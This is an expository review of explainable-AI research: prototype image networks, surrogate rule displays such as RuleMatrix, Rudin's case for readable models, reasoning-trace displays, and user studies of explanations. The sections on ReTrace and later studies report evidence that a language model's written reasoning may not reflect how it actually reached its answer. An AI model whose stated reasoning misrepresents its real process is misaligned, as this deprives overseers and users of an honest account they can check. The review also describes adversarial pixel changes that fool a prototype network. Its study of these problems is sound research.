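ResNet50 and VGG19 are standard networks that supply the grid of vectors. In the original display, more than half of ProtoTree's matches in new photographs appeared to involve twigs or sky, but PRP placed almost all of them at least partly on the bird. The 5% threshold for counting a match as on the bird is lenient, since an area that is nine-tenths foliage would still meet it. Even so, a user who distrusted ProtoTree because its boxes showed background would usually have been wrong about what it was matching.

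The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise pictures hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark, in the training images.

Their results also qualify the finding about receptive fields. Masking the right 2% of pixels removed more than four-fifths of the score for ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet50. For ProtoTree's prototypes, it took about 7%. A score may therefore depend on the entire photograph in principle but mostly on a small area in practice. The evidence is not conclusive, because the network was not trained on photographs with holes in them, and the holes themselves may lower the score.

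Tracing the score requires no retraining and leaves the decision unchanged. It takes extra computing time, and PRP takes about 1.4 times as long as Smoothgrads. It also may not work equally well for every network. Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored a photograph's pixels in each method's order of importance. For a version of ResNet18, recovering the original score took 25.4% of the pixels with PRP and 96.8% with the enlarged grid. For a version of ResNet50, it took all of the pixels with PRP and 97.8% with the enlarged grid.

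### Alike to the network but not to the eye

Even if the box were placed perfectly, the user would still have to work out why the two areas count as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if its similarity scores match their own sense of which patches look alike. They ran two experiments to show that the scores sometimes don't match.

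In one experiment, researchers took bird photographs that the network had classified correctly and changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They calculated the changes to move a prototype's best match to an obviously wrong part of the photograph. For example, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the stomach with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species.

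Hoffmann and colleagues then tried this on 200 photographs, counting a success if they could move any of the five strongest matches to any other place. They succeeded with 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93% for another. That is a generous definition of success, and such changes won't occur by chance, because they have to be calculated for a particular network and photograph. The box was also accurate here, since the network did find its best match at the stomach. The experiment shows that a high score doesn't guarantee any resemblance that a person could see.

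The other experiment used ordinary JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint marks that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

| Network | Accuracy with the same compression | Accuracy on the originals |
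|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

About half of the photographs were the same in both tests, because photographs of those species were never compressed. The whole drop in accuracy therefore came from the other half, where ResNet-18's accuracy must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. The network had learned to use compression marks to recognise the species in that half.

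No user could have discovered this from the display, which showed a patch of the new bird beside a similar-looking patch of a training bird. Both patches contained the marks, but nothing showed that the marks mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images. If a hospital collected scans of sick patients from one machine and scans of healthy patients from another, a doctor looking at two similar patches would be unlikely to notice that the network was recognising the machine.

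They also tried to repair both faults. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but it reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, reduced accuracy far less, leaving it at 76% to 78% on the original photographs. It also almost closed the gap between compressed and original photographs and made the similarity scores less erratic. However, this remedy works only if the developer already suspects the problem.

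### A smaller window

Instead of drawing a better box around the same calculation, Carmichael and colleagues changed the calculation to fit the box. Their PixPNet takes its feature vectors from an earlier layer in some versions, before the receptive fields have grown too large. It then marks the exact area on which each vector depends, so nothing outside that area can affect the score. This area can still be large, as their results on uncropped bird photographs show:

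| Source of the feature vectors | Average share of the photograph that a vector depends on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

The paper's summary claims better interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy", but here there is a trade-off between the two. The most accurate version depends on the whole photograph, so a box correctly showing the area it used would have to surround all of it. Narrowing that area to about a tenth of the photograph lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Even the narrowest version in the table is still about as accurate as Chen and colleagues' single ProtoPNet networks, which scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on uncropped photographs.

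PixPNet also simplifies the last step by adding up the scores of a species' own 10 prototypes without weights, whereas fully explaining a ProtoPNet total requires 2,000 scores and 2,000 weights. But even a correctly drawn box doesn't show which details inside it produced the match. If compression marks in the box were responsible, the user would still see only a bird's head.

### Training prototypes to be consistent

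*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the mismatch between a network's prototypes and what people see as similar. It illustrates the problem with drawings of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad if it contains neither. A network that learns only to separate happy pictures from sad ones may store the sun and the dog as a single prototype because both lead to the same answer, even though they look nothing alike to a person.

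PIP-Net therefore begins by training the network to assign the same prototype to corresponding patches in two altered versions of each photograph. The alterations are changes that a person would consider unimportant. The network learns to name the species only after this first stage.

Nauta and colleagues tested the result by taking the 10 patches that best matched each prototype and checking how often they contained the same part of a bird, such as an eye or a wing. The average was 93% for PIP-Net, 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. Some of this gain came from PIP-Net's newer underlying network, because it reached only 65% with the ResNet type that the older systems used. Misplaced patches may also have lowered the older systems' figures.

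PIP-Net was 84.3% accurate on birds and needed about four prototypes to explain the chosen species. When it detects no familiar features, it can give every species a near-zero score, so the display can report that the network wasn't trained on such images. On a broader collection of everyday images, it was 85% accurate, compared with 91% for an ordinary network of the same type. Because it records only whether a prototype is present, it can't distinguish categories that differ only in the number of identical parts.

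Patches that consistently show the same thing can still be in the wrong place. PIP-Net still assumes that a cell in the grid describes the same position in the photograph, an assumption Carmichael and colleagues dispute. Ten patches that all show a wing are much easier to understand than a mixture of suns and dogs, but they don't prove that the score came from the wing.

### Evaluations since 2025

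Recent work treats these faults as open problems. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, notes that it is still unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or both. A second AI model could write a caption such as "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring", but this would describe what that model found in the patch, which might have nothing to do with the score.

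The review favours changing one property of the photograph, such as its colour, to see whether the prototype still matches. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already done this with ProtoPNet, changing hue, shape, texture, saturation and contrast. The results come from the network itself, so they are more faithful than a caption. However, they cover only the properties someone chose to change, which did not include compression.

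In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) assembled 22 measures to compare ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third network on four image collections. In one collection, they gave the training and test photographs different backgrounds to test whether the prototypes depend on the animal or its surroundings. They draw their pictures with PRP instead of enlarging the grid. They consider such models not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions, citing earlier studies in which people struggled to predict a network's answer from its explanation.

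Zhu, Fan and colleagues report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually concentrate on redundant concepts, so several pictures on a screen may give only one reason for the decision. A single prototype can also mix different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a system that asks users to help split such prototypes. In a test with artificial birds, it split one into "a red wing with a leg" and "a leg only", which is an improvement, although the first still combines two parts.

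A designer can now avoid many misplaced boxes by tracing the score to the pixels or limiting what each vector depends on, and can then check the result. *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses a test that changes only the pixels outside the marked area. The test measures how far the box moves, how much the prototype's score falls, whether prototypes of other species outscore it, and whether accuracy drops. A display that passed would have a well-placed box, but it could still fail Hoffmann and colleagues' compression test, because the compression marks that misled their networks were inside the box as well.

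## RuleMatrix: rules drawn over a model that has none

ProtoPNet's similarity scores determine its decisions, even though its boxes may be in the wrong place. Most neural networks, by contrast, contain no rules or precedents that a person could read. To show such a network's decisions as rules, a designer has to fit a surrogate model that imitates the network and display the surrogate's rules.

Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, did this for doctors, bankers and other specialists who have to work with machine learning but know little about it. Their software never looks inside the complex model. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, in four steps:

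1. It estimates how the facts are distributed in the model's training data.
2. It draws artificial cases from that distribution, often two to four times as many as there are real ones.
3. It runs the complex model on each artificial case and records the output.
4. It fits an ordered list of if-then rules that reproduces those outputs as closely as it can.

The last two steps don't use the true outcomes. If the model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers, a good surrogate should refuse them too.

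The order of the rules matters because only the first rule that fits a case applies. In a list that Ming and colleagues extracted from a network for predicting diabetes, the first rule predicts the disease when blood glucose is above 176. Every later rule therefore applies only to patients with a reading of 176 or less, even though that condition isn't written in the rule.

The display is a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each fact, such as age or body mass index. A grey box in a cell marks the range that the rule requires. A reader can compare the age limits of 20 rules by looking down the age column. To the left, a stream of cases flows past the rules and branches wherever a rule applies, which reminds the reader of the order of the rules.

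To the right, each rule has its predicted outcome and fidelity score. A bar shows what the complex model predicted for the same cases, with stripes where it was wrong. The display thus separates errors in how the rules describe the model from the model's own errors about patients.

### How well the rules matched, and who read them

Ming and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets, using three neural networks and one other hard-to-read model for each. Average fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, it fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 92.1% with two and 89.1% with four. Adding artificial cases generally raised fidelity but made the lists much longer. Ming and colleagues suggest adding cases until fidelity is good or the list gets too long, perhaps at 60 rules.

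The RuleMatrix user study had nine participants, aged 22 to 30. Six were graduate students in computer science, and three had done research related to machine learning. None was a doctor or other specialist the display was meant for. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, they answered questions about 20 rules extracted from a diabetes network, such as which rule was most reliable and where the network was most likely to be wrong. Of their 126 answers, 120 were correct.

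So people used to technical material can learn to read the grid quickly. Two of the six errors came from confusing "x < 29" with "29 < x" in the written answer choices. Ming and colleagues took this as a sign that pictures show ranges better than text does, but they didn't test a text-only version for comparison.

### What 94% agreement can hide

Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applications and a surrogate agrees with it on 940. That sounds reassuring until the applications are divided by the model's decision:

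| Model's decision | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (900) | 880 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Refused (100) | 40 | 60 | 60% |

Refused applicants are most likely to ask for reasons, and the surrogate is wrong about 40 of them. If the bank looked up the rule for one of those 40, it would find a reason for approving the loan.

RuleMatrix's separate score for each rule can fail to show how well the surrogate matches the model's refusals. Suppose one rule produces all the surrogate's approvals and another all its refusals. The approval rule matches the model in 880 of 920 cases, or 96%, which the display colours green. The refusal rule matches in 60 of 80, or 75%, which it colours yellow. But the model refused 100 applicants, and the surrogate refused only 60 of them. Neither score shows this 60%, the figure that matters to refused applicants, because the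 display groups people by the surrogate's decision and not the model's. The 40 missing refusals would appear only as a thin strip in the bar beside the approval rule. A bank could avoid this by also calculating fidelity for the model's refusals alone.

Even when a rule list matches the model's decision, it may give the wrong reason. Suppose one list refuses applicants who have missed two or more payments, and another refuses those who have moved house in the past year. If the same people tend to do both, each list could agree with the model in 940 cases. An applicant who saw the second list might stay at the same address for a year, apply again, and be refused because of the missed payments.

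If two yes-or-no facts always occur together in the data, both lists could even score 100%. RuleMatrix's artificial cases would not tell the lists apart, because the software samples such facts only in combinations that occur in the training data. Someone would have to run the model on an invented applicant who had moved but missed no payments.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real example of this problem. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores. Race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race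 at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't.

She argues more generally that a surrogate with perfect fidelity to the complex model would make that model unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having must be wrong somewhere. At 90% agreement, it is wrong about one person in ten. She concludes that if readers can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the model behind them.

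The software can catch some of these errors by running both models on the same applicant and withholding the explanation when they disagree. This would catch all 40 mismatched refusals, but it would leave those applicants without an explanation and would miss the list that gave a recent move as the reason. Rudin's point about different facts is therefore harder to answer than her point about percentages. It would also be difficult to meet the European Court's demand for the procedure and principles "actually applied" with a surrogate.

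Rudin recommends using a readable model to make the decision itself. As an alternative to COMPAS, she offers three rules that the program CORELS learned from data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

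A defendant can check the three rules by hand. He can also see that they predict arrest for any 19-year-old man, and object to that.

Researchers disagree about whether readable models are accurate enough. Rudin says that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of offences, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the difference between methods was at most 1%. Ming and colleagues assume the opposite, and cite a hospital project in which a neural network clearly outperformed a simpler model, although the medical experts thought the network too risky to use. Rudin accepts that some applications may need an unreadable model, but says she hasn't come across such an application.

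The diabetes example could have tested her claim. The network was 79% accurate on its training data, and the 22 extracted rules agreed with it 91% of the time. Since there are only two possible predictions, exactly one of them is right whenever the rules and the network disagree, so the rules' own accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 88%. Ming and colleagues don't report it, but if it was close to 79%, a clinic could have used the rules instead of the network.

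Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an unreadable model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This requirement seems modest and would supply the missing number. Her stricter proposal would ban unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well.

Rudin also includes case-based reasoning among her alternatives but, as ProtoPNet's misplaced boxes show, a readable design doesn't guarantee a truthful display.

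### An approximation in a developer's hands

Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That label makes them easier to defend as tools for finding errors. She cites a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that "even an explainable model", meaning one with a separate explanation added, would have exposed the problem. But she also warns that a surrogate gives developers a second model to debug.

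Ming and colleagues used their display in this way on the diabetes network. The rules suggested that young patients and those with very high glucose were easy to classify, so the team filtered out these and other clear cases. The network was right on only 56% of the 62 patients who remained. The team added 31 training examples from this group and trained new networks. Over ten runs each, average accuracy on the test patients rose from 72.4% to 75.5%.

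The gain is small. The best new network classified nine more of the 192 test patients correctly than the best old one, and Ming and colleagues didn't check whether extra examples of other patients would have helped as much. But they used the surrogate only to decide where to look, then measured the network's own errors against real diagnoses, so a misleading rule would only have wasted some of their time. A refused applicant can't run the bank's model to check a rule, so a surrogate that is useful to a developer can be unsafe in a refusal letter.

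### ReTrace: a map of what a model wrote

Some language models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. These models determine the steps themselves, whereas the models in a Rulemap answer single questions in a tree that a person has drawn. They generate the reasoning word by word, just as they generate the answer. Researchers often call this text a reasoning trace, but it isn't a record of steps the program executed, as MYCIN's history tree is.

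*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) displays the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that shows its reasoning in full. The software splits the text into numbered steps at the line breaks. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then groups consecutive steps into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and giving the final answer. It also divides the phases into smaller parts, such as "try alternative", and summarises each part.

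ReTrace has two layouts. Space-Filling Nodes gives each phase a coloured block of equal size, which opens to show its parts and then the original text. This makes the structure clear but can make a brief phase look as important as a long one. Sequential Timeline puts the phases in order from left to right, with lengths proportional to their number of steps. This shows their relative lengths, but a short phase may be too narrow to notice or click.

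Felder and colleagues compared both layouts against plain text in a study of 18 people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Each person used all three displays, each with a different problem: a school maths question, a reading exercise and a logic puzzle.

| Median result | Plain text | Space-Filling Nodes | Sequential Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
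| Error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to plain text. The large improvement in the second row means little, because both layouts displayed the share of checking directly. The improvement in participants' summaries is more informative, although they could draw on summaries Gemini had written. The layouts didn't make participants significantly faster or better at judging whether the answer was correct. Participants judged correctly in 17 of 18 trials with plain text, 17 with the nodes and 16 with the timeline.

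People also rated the logical soundness of the reasoning at a median of 5 out of 5 when it was shown as nodes, and 4 when shown as plain text or on the timeline. The reasoning was the same in each format, so the tidy nodes may have made it look sounder, though the difference could be chance in such a small study.

ReTrace can mislead readers in two ways. Gemini may summarise a passage badly, though the reader can open the original text and check. The original text may also misrepresent how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, and the reader has no way to detect that using ReTrace. Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace doesn't address this second problem, yet they write that such displays make the model less of a "black box".

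### Steps that may not produce the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school maths questions from the same collection as ReTrace's maths problem, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 5.1% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On hard arithmetic, the figure for Gemma was 64.5%, so the steps mattered much more when the problem was difficult. The test doesn't show whether the steps accurately describe the model's internal computation, since a step could do so without influencing the answer.

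In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of two much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. On easy questions, they could read the final answer from this activity long before the text revealed it. On hard questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. The text also changed direction almost only in responses where the internal signal shifted sharply, so the written reasoning isn't just a performance.

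Readers can't easily pick out the steps that matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times after each step of their maths solutions to see how often they reached the same answer. For one model, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the odds of reaching that answer. In one solution, the model wrote two similar sentences saying it might have made an error. The first didn't change the odds, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, given only the text, were poor at identifying the steps that changed the odds, especially in correct solutions. A step that doesn't change the odds can still be logically necessary, because the model might have written something equivalent anyway.

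Gemini also works from the text alone, so ReTrace's blocks don't reliably show which steps were decisive. A display could instead colour each step by its measured effect, but measuring a 300-step solution would require about 15,000 restarts.

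## Experiments: what lay users gain from rules and examples

Readers in the ReTrace study rated the same reasoning as sounder when tidy blocks replaced plain text. A display can therefore improve people's opinion of a decision without telling them more about it, so it matters what an experiment measures. Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

1. Liking the display.
2. Feeling that one understands the system.
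3. Predicting what the system will do with a new case.
4. Noticing when the system is wrong.

Claimants at Nora's council might like its chart of rules, feel that they understand it, and correctly predict whom the program will refuse, yet never notice that a programmer had mistyped the income limit. JusticeBot's survey covered only whether users liked the explanation and felt that they understood it.

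### Advice on insulin, with and without reasons

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison of rules with past cases. They invented a program that advises people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Ninety people without diabetes, 45 in each of two experiments, imagined that they had the condition. They were 18 to 64 years old, and their education ranged from vocational training to university.

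In each experiment, one group saw rule-based explanations, another saw example-based explanations, and a third saw only the advice. The paper illustrates the difference with a cold day. The rule-based explanation is that the program advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The example-based explanation cites yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and a lower dose proved correct, and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose proved correct.

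The first experiment tested understanding. Participants worked through 18 practice situations, each with three facts, such as hours of sleep or planned exercise. They then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted the program's advice and named the fact that would decide it.

The second experiment tested participants' decisions. The program was now right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned after each practice situation whether their own choice had been correct. In the 30 test situations, they saw the advice and any explanation, then chose a dose.

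| Compared with no explanation | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding fact | Better | No clear difference |
| Predicting the advice in new situations | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Feeling of understanding the program | Stronger | No clear difference |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often | More often |
| Choosing the correct dose | No clear difference | No clear difference |

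Rules helped people identify which fact mattered. They also made people feel that they understood the program, but this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they could predict its advice (−0.007, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also measured confidence separately from accuracy. Its participants had to work out the goal of a program that learns from rewards. With one type of explanation, a summary of the rewards the program expected, their accuracy didn't rise with their confidence.

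### Why the rules didn't help people predict

One likely reason is that the insulin program was easy to guess. Even without explanations, participants named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, which left limited room for improvement.

Memory may also have affected the results, because the explanations were no longer on the screen when people made their predictions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested this by asking participants to predict a system's output for mushrooms and for wines, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without it. One group saw rules, another saw weights (numbers showing how much each fact counts), and a third saw a mixture.

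Rules helped significantly more while people could see them than after they had disappeared, whereas weights helped about equally in both conditions. With explanations in view, people who had rules predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases correctly, against 65.6% for those who had weights. For the wines, people remembered weights better than rules, and those who had weights predicted 72.3% of cases correctly once the explanation was gone.

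Van der Waa and colleagues concluded from the insulin experiment that rules of this kind are not enough for predicting a system's behaviour, but they tested only what people could remember. A claimant who keeps the refusal letter can reread the rule before applying again, so the 2026 result is more relevant and more encouraging for that person.

Van der Waa and colleagues instead think that people couldn't apply the rules to new situations mainly because the explanations gave no causes. Several participants told them that the explanations were useful but lacked causes. This complaint resembles Clancey's about the tetracycline rule, which gave an age limit without mentioning stained teeth. Their idea is plausible, but the experiments don't test it because no group in either one received an explanation with causes.

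### Following advice that is wrong

In the second insulin experiment, the program made mistakes because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, temperatures above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the program's rule started at 31. A rule explanation could therefore describe the program's rule accurately even though the rule itself was wrong, as with the mistyped income limit. Participants had feedback from 18 practice situations to help them notice such errors.

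Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, and van der Waa and colleagues conclude that this happened even when the advice was incorrect. But their measure of persuasion counts all the advice a person followed and doesn't score incorrect advice separately. The invented figures below, which assume 20 pieces of correct advice and 10 of incorrect advice, show why this matters.

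| | No explanation | Misleading explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| All advice followed | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Correct doses | 21 | 21 | 25 |

People follow 23 pieces of advice with either explanation, so the two are equally persuasive and differ only in how many correct doses people choose. In the real experiment, people given explanations followed more advice but didn't choose significantly more correct doses, which looks more like the misleading column. But their scores did rise slightly, and with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile improvement.

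The evidence is also weaker for rules than for examples. The *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect) was below 0.001 for examples but 0.049 for rules, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The figure for rules leaves out one person in that group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues note that the exclusion affected the result.

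Participants were poor judges of the program's overall reliability. In the first experiment, the program was always right and nobody received feedback, yet people estimated on average that it was right 75% of the time. In the second, the program was right 67% of the time and participants had seen its mistakes, but their average estimate was also 75%.

### Later studies of right and wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores correct and incorrect advice separately. When an AI system's advice was correct, adding a written explanation raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was incorrect, people overrode it and corrected the mistake in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one. That small drop could easily be due to chance.

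On this evidence, explanations can improve the overall result when a system is usually right, because people accept more of its good advice. They had no effect on the fourth outcome. According to the paper, the contrast should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people that found a more harmful effect. People who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was incorrect. Results differ on whether explanations make people worse at rejecting wrong advice, but neither the 2026 experiment nor Bansal's showed any sign of improvement.

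The effect of an explanation may depend on its content. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw answers from a language model, some of them wrong, with different kinds of explanation. Those who had some familiarity with a problem but weren't confident of solving it performed best, and were least likely to accept wrong answers, when the explanation listed points for and against the answer.

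People who couldn't solve the problem at all did better when they saw points for and against the answer, a summary of the model's reasoning, or the full reasoning than when they saw only the answer. People performed about as well with the points for and against as with the summary, but they accepted fewer wrong answers with the points for and against.

This may help explain why the insulin examples were so persuasive. Each explanation paired a day on which the program's advice had proved correct with a contrasting day on which different advice had proved correct under different conditions. Both examples supported the program's judgement, and neither gave a reason to doubt the advice being explained. HYPO's three-turn arguments did give such reasons, since each side attacked the other's precedent. None of these experiments tested whether that format would make lay readers more alert to mistakes.

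### Tables, trees and written rules

The same rules can appear in several formats. Jin and colleagues note that written rules and decision trees carry similar information but look different to users, because one is text and the other is a diagram. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) set out to compare how easy tables, trees and written rules are to understand, at a time when most research on predictive models focused on making them more accurate.

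A table may have an advantage over a written list because it can name each fact once, at the top of a column, as RuleMatrix does, while a list has to repeat the name in every rule that uses it. In an experiment with 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, which the 2025 review cites, longer explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. A large tree can cause the same difficulty if it tests one fact on many branches.

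Satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing an explanation style. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three styles for explaining forecasts about business processes: rules, lists of the most important facts, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the forecast. People found the rules most satisfying and easiest to understand, but none of the styles significantly changed their confidence in their own decisions.

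The paper suggests that counterfactuals may improve performance but be less satisfying and less simple. It also reports that lists of important facts may make people agree with the system less often in low-accuracy scenarios, which is useful. People liked rules best, so a designer who chose a style by preference might have missed both effects.

### A conversation instead of a proof tree

A conversation lets the user ask about one step at a time. In *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, Xu, Collenette and colleagues built a dialogue system for a program that advises on Covid-19 restrictions. They concentrated on disagreements in which the user's facts or rules differ from the program's.

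In one example, Harry and Sara want to meet. The rule allows this if both have had a vaccine, neither has had an alert from a contact-tracing app, and neither has symptoms. The program doesn't know that Harry has had his vaccine, so it advises against the meeting. The conversation then goes as follows:

1. The user asks why they can't meet.
2. The program asks why the user thinks they can.
3. The user selects the rule about meeting from a menu.
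4. The program checks the rule's conditions against its own conclusions and finds that it can't establish Harry's vaccination. It asks why the user believes in it.
5. The user replies that it is one of the facts they started with, and the program announces that it has found the difference.

Xu and colleagues prove that such a conversation always ends by identifying a fact or rule that one side has and the other lacks. The proof assumes that both sides reason correctly and have a finite set of statements to discuss. Neither side may ask the same question twice, so they eventually run out of questions. The rules of the conversation ensure that someone can always make another move until they find a difference.

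Twenty-four volunteers each worked through one disagreement using the conversation and another using a proof tree, a diagram of the program's reasoning. They then had to say what the difference was. Four people used each format in each of the six scenarios. In two scenarios, the proof tree was a single box with a message that the program couldn't prove the conclusion.

| Program's proof tree | Correct answers with the tree | Correct answers with the conversation |
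|---|---|---|
| One box (two scenarios) | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 6 to 18 boxes (four scenarios) | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

All of the conversation's advantage came from scenarios where the tree contained nothing useful. Those scenarios still matter, because a refused claimant is likely to face a result of "not proved". But a tree could also show which conditions failed, and MYCIN could already look for what had kept its rules from applying. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the conversation with such a tree.

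Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the conversation. Eight people had seen a one-box tree, so at least 12 of the 16 who saw a fuller tree preferred the conversation, even though the fuller trees led to just as many correct answers as the conversation did. A shorter account of the experiment, *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, calls conversation preferable to a graph in most cases, which is true of people's preferences but not of their success in finding the difference.

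Conversation may help more in complicated cases. With the largest tree, which had 18 boxes, people rated the conversation 3 out of 4 for ease and the tree 1.5, though three out of four people found the difference with each. The volunteers were staff and students from a computer science department, so people with no technical training might struggle sooner with a tree. They might also struggle with the conversation's menus of rules, which Xu and colleagues admit demanded a lot of mental effort.

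### Watching a route planner search

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, tested whether people understood a path-planning algorithm better when they saw a drawing of its search, which a navigation screen leaves out. They designed six levels of detail but used only five in the experiment, because some people in trial runs couldn't finish in time when the least detailed level was included.

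The 40 participants were staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no detailed knowledge of route-planning algorithms. Each studied one of two of these algorithms. Theta* searches a fixed grid and always finds the same route on the same map. Informed RRT* scatters random points across the map and connects them, so its route can vary.

Participants could add and remove obstacles and watch the route change. Each level kept everything from the one before and added something new. At each level, participants answered the same eight questions, such as whether the algorithm always finds the shortest route, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

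| Detail added | Theta*: correct | Theta*: confidence | Informed RRT*: correct | Informed RRT*: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on the search | 32% | 58.5 | 47% | 57.3 |
| 2. Grid or random points | 42% | 63.2 | 53% | 62.4 |
| 3. Places explored | 44% | 66.2 | 57% | 65.3 |
| 4. Tree of routes tried | 49% | 70.3 | 61% | 69.5 |
| 5. Search step by step | 54% | 75.2 | 63% | 72.8 |

Two of the questions were true or false and the other six had four possible answers, so guessing every answer would get about 31% right on average. At the first level, people who studied Theta* did no better than that, despite an average confidence of 58.5. By the fifth level they had improved considerably, but they still got nearly half the answers wrong.

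Confidence rose with each level for wrong answers as well as right ones. People were generally more confident when they were right, so their confidence still gave some information about accuracy. For Theta*, the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers narrowed slightly, from about 26 points to 21. The danger is that someone who has misread the picture becomes surer of the mistake as more detail appears.

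Some of these mistakes came from the display, which coloured the whole grid square around each point, although Theta* examines single points. Many participants concluded that the algorithm was examining regions, and some changed a correct answer to a wrong one at the two most detailed levels. ProtoPNet's boxes had a similar fault.

Participants made other mistakes because they lacked the reason for what the algorithm did. Theta* always continues from the point with the lowest estimated cost, so its position can jump around the map, which some participants took for random movement. The costs would have helped them see the pattern, but cost values were the only element that participants did not generally rate as highly useful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what they needed to know.

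People scored higher on the random method than on Theta*, although Zou and Borst had expected the random method to be harder to understand. They suggest that scattered points make a random strategy easy to see, while the orderly grid makes it hard to see how Theta* chooses its next step.

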